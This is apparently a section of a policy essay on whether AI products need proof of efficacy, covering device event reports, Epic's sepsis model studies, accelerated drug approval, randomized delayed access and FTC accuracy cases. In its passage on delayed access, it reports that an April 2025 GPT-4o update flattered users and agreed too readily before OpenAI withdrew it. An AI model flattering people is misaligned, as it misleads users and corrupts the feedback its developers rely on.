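Event reports miss some defects. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. A product's failure to help is much harder to detect than a defect.

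Evidence gathered after release can fail to show that a product is ineffective, partly because nobody has cause to report it. Babic and colleagues imagine software meant to help emergency doctors decide whom to see first. If the doctors find it useless, they will ignore it but won't report a malfunction, so the maker will have nothing to pass on to the FDA.

MAUDE also doesn't include the number of times people used each device, so its report counts alone can't show which device has the higher rate of reports. If one device has 275 reports from 10 million uses and another has 2 reports from 1,000 uses, the second has a rate more than 70 times as high.

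Even a correct rate would need a comparison. If 20 of every 1,000 patients die after a hospital adopts a tool, the tool may have prevented five deaths or caused five, depending on whether 25 or 15 would have died without it. Reports about Banbar, the sham diabetes remedy, would have described deaths from diabetes, which also occurred among people who didn't take it.

Many AI errors also can't be detected from a single case. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That should happen one time in five even if the estimate is right, so it isn't evidence of a fault. If the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high, but only someone with all 100 records can tell. Hospitals have such records, and one hospital used its own to test a product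 that hundreds of others had already bought.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and treating it early can save lives. Epic, whose record-keeping software had 42 percent of the US acute care market in 2024 according to TechTarget, built a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They published the results as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), from which this table follows:

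| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases and also raised many false alarms. Only 12 percent of the hospital stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. If we picked one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the model would score the one with sepsis higher 63 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and Epic had reported a figure substantially higher than 63 percent.

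An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet noticed the problem. The model caught 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. Those 183 patients were 7 percent of all the sepsis patients. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* mistakenly gives the 7 percent as the share of patients with late antibiotics whom the model identified. That share must be higher.

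Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers replied that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was not the one that matters to patients.

A later study of 77,000 patients suggests why the model had looked better to its maker. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024), the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time doctors already suspected the condition.

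Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems and found that it did better than the original at all of them. When the threshold was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the original. Evidence gathered after release may therefore have helped improve the product, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

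Even the second version's measured accuracy depends on whether researchers evaluate it by hospital stay or by individual prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Using the highest relevant score from each stay, it found 6 false alerts for every true one. It found 24 when predictions were assessed hour by hour, which is closer to what staff experience. The hospitals had not adapted the model to local patients, and doing so would probably have improved both figures.

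All of these studies measured accuracy, and they give a hospital good reason to doubt the first version. None compared patients whose doctors saw the alerts with similar patients whose doctors did not, so the studies can't show how many lives either version saves. A hospital could find out by switching on the alerts in randomly chosen wards first.

FDA did not review Epic's tool before hospitals began using it, and Pew notes that no central system monitored how it performed. In 2022 FDA clarified that software giving a risk score for a condition should be regulated as a device, according to MedTech Dive. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) includes, as an example of a device, software that detects sepsis from patient records and alerts staff, partly because staff have too little time to check its reasoning. FDA cleared a rival monitor from Bayesian Health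 on April 30, 2026, and MedCity News (2026) describes it as the first cleared AI system that monitors patients for sepsis continuously. This implies that Epic's tool had no such clearance.

### Early sale in exchange for later proof

If ordinary surveillance can't prove a benefit, a regulator could allow early sale on condition that the company runs a proper study afterwards. The FDA has done this with drugs since 1992, when it introduced accelerated approval based on surrogate endpoints during the AIDS epidemic.

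The trials that should confirm a benefit are often late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 drug applications with unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of them had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Researchers at Harvard Medical School later examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that 20 of these uses (43 percent) helped patients live longer or better, but FDA had converted 29 (63 percent) to regular approval. FDA had therefore granted some of them regular approval based on another surrogate.

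In 2011, FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023. Under a law passed in December 2022, FDA can require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

A simple model shows why lateness matters so much. Suppose a share p of products work. Each month, a product that works does an amount of good b, and one that doesn't does an amount of harm c, perhaps by replacing something better. A study takes T months. If the company sells the product during the study, users gain T extra months of the products that work. But they also have the useless ones for those T months, plus L months of delay in finishing the study and removing the product. Early sale does more good than harm if

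**p × b × T > (1 − p) × c × (T + L).**

If b and c are equal, the study takes 12 months and there is no delay, early sale is worthwhile when more than half of products work. With a two-year delay, more than three-quarters have to work. If useless products stay on sale for 12 years, as Makena did, the threshold is 92 percent.

The result also depends on how much harm a useless product does. If c is only a tenth of b, selling early is worthwhile even with a two-year delay, as long as at least 23 percent of products work. This case includes a chatbot that writes mediocre birthday poems, but not one that gives useless advice about chest pain.

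Germany has tried to limit the delay. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe health apps that public insurers pay for. An app without sufficient proof can get a provisional listing for a year if its maker has a plan for a comparative study, and the regulator can extend this by up to another year. The maker must then show a benefit, or the app comes off the list.

About four in five of the apps listed in the first four years entered provisionally. Most of those that have completed their trial period have been listed permanently, and a minority have left. The success rate depends on whether apps still on trial are counted. If 60 apps enter provisionally, 30 prove a benefit, 10 leave and 20 are still on trial, the rate is 75 percent of completed cases but 50 percent of all entrants. Critics have also pointed out that many of the studies compared an app with a waiting list or usual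 care and relied on patients' own reports, so an app could pass even if it worked no better than a leaflet.

FDA has begun a similar experiment, a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies can collect data from real use while exempt from the premarket authorization requirement. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. If the company only tracks callers' symptoms, it may mistake natural recovery for an effect of the calls, since people often seek therapy when they feel worst. It would need to compare callers with similar people who did not get the calls.

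The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises the question of whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This approach would suit products that change quickly. Monitoring after sale would also include patients whom trials tend to exclude, and could detect small effects or rare failures that a trial of a few hundred people would miss.

The main argument against relying on evidence gathered after release is that a company has the most reason to produce evidence when it can't sell its product without it. Once the product is on sale, a study can only threaten revenue the company already has. Users may also become unwilling to serve as a control group, as in METR's second trial of programmers, where many refused to work without AI. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they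 should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data. This would restore much of the incentive to finish studies on time, because a late study would end sales instead of extending them. The regulator would still have to let the clearance expire even if people had come to rely on the product.

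### What AI developers record

The developer of a general-purpose model has more information about its users than most device makers have about theirs. In 2025 OpenAI and academic economists used software to classify about a million ChatGPT conversations. Nearly 80 percent fell into three groups: practical guidance, looking for information, and writing.

Such a study supplies two parts of an efficacy claim, the people and the use, which a developer can only guess at before release. A regulator could use it to choose which roles to examine or to weight an average benefit. It does not supply the outcome or the comparator. The researchers estimated from users' next messages whether they seemed satisfied, and good exchanges far outnumbered bad ones. But users can be satisfied without benefiting, like the students in Turkey who learned less with a chatbot and did not notice.

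To supply the missing comparison, Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI. By these estimates, Claude cut the time for a typical task by about 80 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that this figure leaves out time people spent checking or correcting the work after the conversation ended. The comparison is also hypothetical, because nobody did the tasks without AI. Experienced programmers were wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work, so a model's estimates for other people's work deserve caution.

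Legally required incident reports cover only serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, a developer must generally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk; injury or death caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The European Union's AI Act also requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as deaths and major disruption of infrastructure. Neither law would require a report if a tutoring chatbot left a million students slightly worse at mathematics.

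### Randomly delayed access

Many developers already give a new version of a model to some customers before others. They could get much better evidence by choosing the early group at random, because the customers still waiting would serve as a control group until they got access.

Suppose a developer offers a new model to half of the support workers who use its product and makes the other half wait eight weeks. The early group resolves a complaint in an average of 19.4 minutes and the waiting group in 20. The offer therefore saved 0.6 minutes. But only 60 percent of the early group switched to the new model, and 10 percent of the waiting group got it some other way. The offer raised use by 50 percentage points, so the saving for those who used the model because of the offer is

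**0.6 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.2 minutes.**

This assumes that the offer affected only people whose use it changed. Comparing users directly with non-users would be less reliable, because people who switch first may be the quickest workers.

The method's great advantage is sample size. By the usual formula, detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 40,000 people per group. If the offer raises the rate of use by only 50 percentage points, the average effect is half as large and the requirement rises to 160,000 per group. Recruiting that many people for a conventional trial would be impractical, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users could do it in a day.

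Companies have already run randomized experiments with AI tools. In a six-month experiment with Microsoft's AI assistant, researchers gave access to randomly chosen workers from a pool of 7,137 at 66 firms. In the second half of the experiment, those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of work that people did, so it is unclear what the employers gained from the saved time.

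Customers who have to wait for one company's model can use a rival's instead. If the rival model is equally good, the experiment will show no benefit, even if both models help enormously. That result would be correct for a buyer choosing between the two, but would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether people are better off with AI at all. Developers also risk losing the customers they keep waiting.

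The two groups can also affect each other. If early users write more code, colleagues in the waiting group may have to review it, which slows the waiting group and makes the model look better. Assigning whole companies to one group or the other would keep most of this effect within one group, but the study would need more people.

Spillovers through competition are harder to remove. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them have early access to a new model that writes better application letters. If 60 people in the early group and 40 in the waiting group get jobs, the model seems to raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The experiment would correctly measure the early users' advantage, but a general release would not produce the same gain, because there would still be only 100 jobs.

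Consent is a smaller problem when people are only waiting for an upgrade, since they keep what they already have. It becomes more serious if the developer wants to link conversations to medical or school records, or has good reason to think the new version fixes a dangerous fault. In the second case, the developer should not make anyone wait.

The most serious limit is that the developer usually can't see the outcome. It knows whether a student came back to the chatbot, but not whether the student passed the exam, so it is tempting to measure approval or repeat visits instead. Before releasing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI compared it with the old version on real users, using an endpoint that rewarded flattery. Users seemed to like the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

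Schools and employers often have the outcome data that developers lack. A school district could give a tutoring product to randomly chosen schools in the autumn and to the rest in the spring, then compare scores on an exam taken without AI just before the second group starts. The developer would have to keep the version fixed for a term, and the result would apply only to that use. Measuring slower effects, such as a gradual loss of skill, would mean making the second group wait longer than most customers would accept. Access also can't be staggered for a model whose weights are free to download, because every school could have it on the first day.

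## Whether efficacy evidence should be a condition of release

No law requires developers of general-purpose models to study whether the models help people, before or after release. The main argument for changing this comes from the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a meeting of experts on drugs, law and AI. Any AI system may do some harm, so a regulator needs evidence of specific benefits to judge whether they outweigh the harm. The institute thought this evidence was lacking. Companies have little reason to produce it voluntarily, but they would if, like drug companies, they could not sell their products without it.

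The institute does not recommend an "FDA for AI", and many of the experts it consulted rejected the idea in that exact form. It thinks the FDA's approach works best for finished applications and may be unworkable for foundation models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Requiring efficacy evidence before release could therefore make sense for software that screens benefit claims but not for the general-purpose model it runs on.

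### Weighing benefits against risks

Weighing risks against benefits makes most sense for drugs, because the same patient gets the benefits and the side effects. With AI, the benefits and risks often fall on different people. Suppose a model saves accountants an hour a day and also helps criminals break into hospital networks. A trial with accountants could measure the time saved precisely, but a regulator would still have to decide how many break-ins that time could justify. For many other uses, the risk is so small that nobody needs proof of a benefit.

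But officials make this trade with or without evidence. When they hold back a model, as they did in June 2026, they also hold back its benefits and have to guess how large those are.

If a product doesn't work, there is no benefit to weigh against its harm. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that such failures are common. From a database of more than 800 AI controversies, they picked out 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down in real conditions or could not do what their sellers claimed.

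In Michigan, a system called MiDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent.

Raji and colleagues found that ethics guidelines and policy proposals tend to assume that AI works. Audits of hiring software, for example, mostly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely whether the people it selects can do the job.

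The researchers selected cases of failure, so the number of cases can't be used to estimate what share of AI products fail. All the cases also predate ChatGPT, and the paper's view that fears of highly capable AI were very premature seems much less plausible now. The cases are still good evidence that an organization can buy a system and keep using it even though it works badly for the people it is used to assess.

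### What users can find out for themselves

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and can often tell whether an answer was useful, so the benefits of AI are at least partly known.

*Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz, 2007) explains why drugs are harder for buyers to judge. Economists call a product a search good if buyers can judge it before buying (the style of a dress), an experience good if they can judge it by using it (the taste of canned tuna), and a credence good if they can hardly judge it at all (a repair to a machine they don't understand). A painkiller is close to an experience good, but most drugs are credence goods. Their effects may be slow or invisible and vary from person to person, so measuring them takes a large sample and careful statistics.

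A birthday poem from a chatbot is nearly a search good, since the user can read it before sending it. A spreadsheet formula is an experience good, since the user has to try it to see whether it works. In both cases, the user finds out within minutes whether the output is good, loses almost nothing if it isn't, and can try again or do the job by hand. For uses like these, a trial before release would cost far more than it could save.

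However, people are better at judging an answer than its effects. Neither the programmers in METR's first trial nor the Turkish students with the plain chatbot noticed that AI had set them back. They could see that the code ran or that they had an answer, but not how they would have done without AI.

The AI Now Institute adds that an AI system often affects people other than the organization using it. An employer may be satisfied with hiring software that rejects good candidates, because the employer never finds out how they would have done.

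Users also discover uses that the developer never thought of, and no trial before release could have proved the benefits of those uses. This seems a decisive objection to holding back a whole model until its developer has shown what it is good for. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that requires evidence only when a company sells a model for a particular use. Under that rule, people could explore the general model freely, as doctors explore off-label uses of drugs, but a company that wanted to sell it as a reading tutor would need evidence that it teaches reading.

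### Whether companies would produce the evidence anyway

A company that pays for a proper trial may lose out to rivals that don't. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, argues that the FDA solved this problem for drugs by requiring every company to run trials, which led companies to compete by raising standards instead of lowering them. But Javorsky overstates how demanding the drug standard is, since a new drug doesn't have to match the best existing treatment.

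Katz reaches a similar conclusion from the company's side. If buyers can't tell good drugs from bad ones, they will pay only for average quality, and the makers of better drugs may leave the market. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem with used cars. Buyers trust FDA approval, so it can make a good drug more valuable. A tutoring company with a well-tested product could benefit from certification in a similar way if its rivals make the same promises without testing.

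Some AI companies run trials voluntarily. Handshake AI, Medly and Google all tested AI tutors, and Penda Health tested its adviser for clinicians. So the claim that sellers won't produce evidence is too strong. But these trials all tested a defined use, and the AI Now Institute observes that makers of general-purpose systems are much less likely to make specific, testable claims. A company that runs trials voluntarily can also choose a weak comparator or withhold a bad result.

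As the late confirmatory trials for drugs suggest, a regulator has the most leverage before sale.

### What delay cost in medicine

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an influential case against the 1962 drug amendments. As Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless new drugs before 1962, their demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned that it didn't work. He compared demand shortly after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference. He concluded that the law had little waste to prevent.

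Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year by reducing spending on ineffective drugs. He also estimated that they lost $300 million to $400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. On these figures, the law's net cost to consumers was $250 million to $350 million a year.

The number of new drugs fell sharply. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, report that companies introduced 233 drugs with new active ingredients from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Congress wanted to keep out useless drugs, so the decline could have been a sign of success. But new drugs' share of sales fell about as steeply, from 20 percent to 5.5 percent, which suggests that companies also introduced fewer important drugs.

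Britain is a partial control group because it did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The American law may explain much of the difference, but the fall in Britain suggests that new drugs were becoming harder to find anyway.

Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is less convincing because it assumes that doctors can learn from experience that a drug is useless, which they often can't do for a credence good. Citrus bioflavonoids stayed on sale for years without an adequate study to support them. Steady demand for a useless drug shows only that doctors have not found out that it is useless. Danzon and Keuffel also think that Peltzman may have overstated the costs by attributing the whole decline in new drugs to the law.

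FDA officials replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. This was nearly true by definition, since FDA would not consider a drug safe and effective until the evidence met its standards. The pharmacologist William Wardell then identified drugs that British doctors considered important and American doctors could not prescribe. FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official had the power to block them. The head of FDA's drug bureau later retracted the agency's statements.

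An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure to be cautious. An FDA commissioner of the period said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. People injured by a product can testify, but those who would have benefited from a product that never became available usually don't know they missed out.

Requiring proof of efficacy did not make the long delays unavoidable. The requirement still applies, but since the 1990s the United States has no longer lagged behind the main European markets in launching major new drugs. Companies began paying fees for faster reviews in 1992, and the median approval time for priority drugs fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. Price controls also gave companies a reason to launch later in parts of Europe.

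Even a three-month trial could take up most of an AI model's time as the leading product. But most users waiting for a new model still have the old one, so they miss only the improvement, whereas a patient waiting for the first effective treatment for a disease may have nothing. Delay would harm AI users most when a new model can do something valuable that no earlier model could.

### Large companies, politics and speech

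If release requires efficacy evidence, only companies that can afford to produce it can release their products. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms as regulation raised its costs and risks. Javorsky concedes that the expense shuts many smaller companies out of drug development.

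For AI, the burden depends on how many uses need efficacy evidence before release. By the earlier estimate, paying trial participants would cost $8 million for 50 uses but only $160,000 for one, which many start-ups could afford. Approval might even help a start-up more than it would help Google, because customers already know Google's name.

Large companies could also gain influence over the regulator. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that industry fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, and notes that a former commissioner joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation. An AI regulator might have another conflict of interest, because it would probably have to test models on computing power rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell AI products.

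The libertarian Cato Institute argued in 2026 that officials who could block a model would probably use that power to punish companies they disliked. It considers the danger especially great for AI because people use AI to create speech. Its main example is the government's restriction of Anthropic's Fable model that summer, when the public did not know what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Cato opposes an FDA-style process for AI but concludes that the informal process used for Fable was in some ways worse, because a formal one would at least require technical reasons and provide due process.

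Much of this objection is about officials' discretion, which an efficacy standard could limit more than a vague test of danger would. If everyone agrees in advance that a support tool must cut the time to resolve a complaint by 10 percent, officials only have to check whether it does. But they would still have to choose the endpoint. To decide whether a chatbot improves people's understanding of politics, for example, they would have to decide which political answers are good.

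The First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, may rule out some versions of a requirement to show efficacy before release. The FDA's control over drugs depends on its control over their marketing, and the AI Now Institute suggests that a rule about sales might be easier to defend for AI. Courts may also treat some of a developer's decisions about what its model says as editorial choices.

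### Rules that ask for less

Advertising law requires evidence only from companies that make claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for making a false claim or for making a claim without evidence. Workado, for example, claimed that the tool it sold for detecting AI-written text was more than 98 percent accurate on text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) reports that independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content.

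The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC has also settled cases with Evolv, over its AI security screening, and with IntelliVision, which claimed that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. DLA Piper (2026) points to a later case against the marketing company CMG as a sign that the agency will protect business customers as well as individuals.

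This approach suits general-purpose models because it doesn't delay their release or require a list of uses. But a developer can avoid it by making vague claims. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that might make this harder. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC reads years of AI marketing as an implied promise of the most reliable answer possible within technical limits. However, the proposal concerns developers who secretly steer a model away from correct answers, so a developer could comply without showing that its model's answers help anyone. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the agency's earlier cases about what AI products can do.

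Advertising law is usually enforced after the sale and protects the buyer. A student whose teacher accuses them of cheating because of an AI detector may never have seen the detector's advertising. The FTC also has limited resources. Its budget was $430 million in 2023, compared with $7.2 billion for the FDA in 2024, and that budget also covers enforcing competition law.

The US Environmental Protection Agency reviews the safety of pesticides before sale, but the law lets it waive the submission of efficacy data, and it does so for most products. The main exception is products that claim to protect public health, such as hospital disinfectants and mosquito repellents, whose makers must submit the data. Even when the agency waives submission, companies must make sure their products work, and the agency can ask for the data.

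This division makes sense because a farmer whose weedkiller fails will notice and can change brands next season, while a nurse can't see whether a disinfectant has killed the bacteria on a bed rail, and the next patient may get the infection. AI law could similarly require safety reviews of powerful models but proof of efficacy only for certain uses.

### Which uses need proof first

The case for requiring proof depends on whether the user can see a failure, who bears it and whether anyone can undo it. The earlier calculation for early sale shows why, if a useless product does harm only for the t months before people stop using it. With the other letters as before (p for the share of products that work, T for the trial's length in months, b and c for the monthly good and harm), selling at once is worthwhile if

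**p × b × T > (1 − p) × c × t.**

For a 12-month trial, this is the share of products that would have to work:

| | Harm equals benefit (c = b) | Harm is four times the benefit (c = 4b) |
|---|---|---|
| People stop after two weeks | 4% | 14% |
| People stop after three years | 75% | 92% |

If users can see a failure, they will soon stop using the product, so t is short. If the failure falls on someone else, t can be long even though the victim notices at once, because the victim can't switch the product off. Harm that nobody can undo makes c larger. Applied to four products, the test gives different answers:

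| Product | Can the user see a failure? | Who bears it? | Can anyone undo it? | Case for proof before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Often, but not lost time | Mainly the employer | Usually | Weak |
| Tutor | Often not | Students | Partly | Moderate |
| Benefits-eligibility tool | Often not | Applicants | Often not fully | Strong |
| Medical adviser | Often not | Patients | Not always | Strong for serious conditions |

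Programmers may misjudge how much time a coding assistant saves, but their employer can measure its own output and cancel the subscription. If a vendor falsely promises to double programmers' speed, advertising law is enough to deal with it. If bad code could injure someone, as in an insulin pump, it makes more sense to require proof that the pump works, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

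The decision is closer for an AI tutor. Students can lose a term's learning without noticing, and their school may have chosen the product for them. But recent trials of AI tutoring have mostly found benefits, and requiring every company to finish a trial first would delay those benefits. A regulator could let companies sell tutors to schools immediately if they started with randomly chosen schools and tested students without AI. If permission to sell expired after a year without good results, a useless tutor would stay in schools for one year instead of three. Immediate sale would then be better than requiring a trial first if more than 50 percent of tutors worked, down from 75 percent without the time limit, assuming a useless tutor harms students as much each year as an effective one helps them.

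The case for requiring efficacy evidence before release is strongest for a benefits-eligibility tool, because the agency may mistake the tool's errors for successes. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 benefits claimants are cheating. A tool that catches 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claimants will flag 1,800 cheats and 4,900 honest people. If the agency counts every flag as a fraud prevented, it will record 6,700 successes, but 73 percent of those flagged will be honest people.

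Requiring proof would also be a relatively small burden here. Caseworkers could keep deciding claims while the tool ran in the background, and independent reviewers could then compare both sets of decisions on a sample of cases. The main endpoint could be the share of eligible people refused. Because the government is the customer, it could write this requirement into its contracts without setting up a new regulator or restricting what companies publish.

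An AI medical adviser needs different evidence for different conditions. Someone with a mild rash can usually see whether a cream works and try another, but someone with chest pain may not get a second chance. A company that sells an adviser for serious symptoms should therefore first have to show that people make better decisions with it than with whatever they would otherwise use. A trial like the Oxford study could measure those decisions without waiting for deaths or hospital admissions. The regulator could require evidence on patients' health after release, since people who can't see a doctor would lose most from a long delay.

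General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case, because many people ask them for medical advice although the developers don't sell them for that purpose. Withholding a model until a trial had tested its medical advice would also deprive people of its help with letters and code. A regulator could instead require a trial within a fixed time once usage data showed that many people were asking about serious symptoms. If the developer missed the deadline, it might have to limit the chatbot's medical answers to telling people where to get care. That would protect some users from bad advice, but others would lose good advice they could not get elsewhere.
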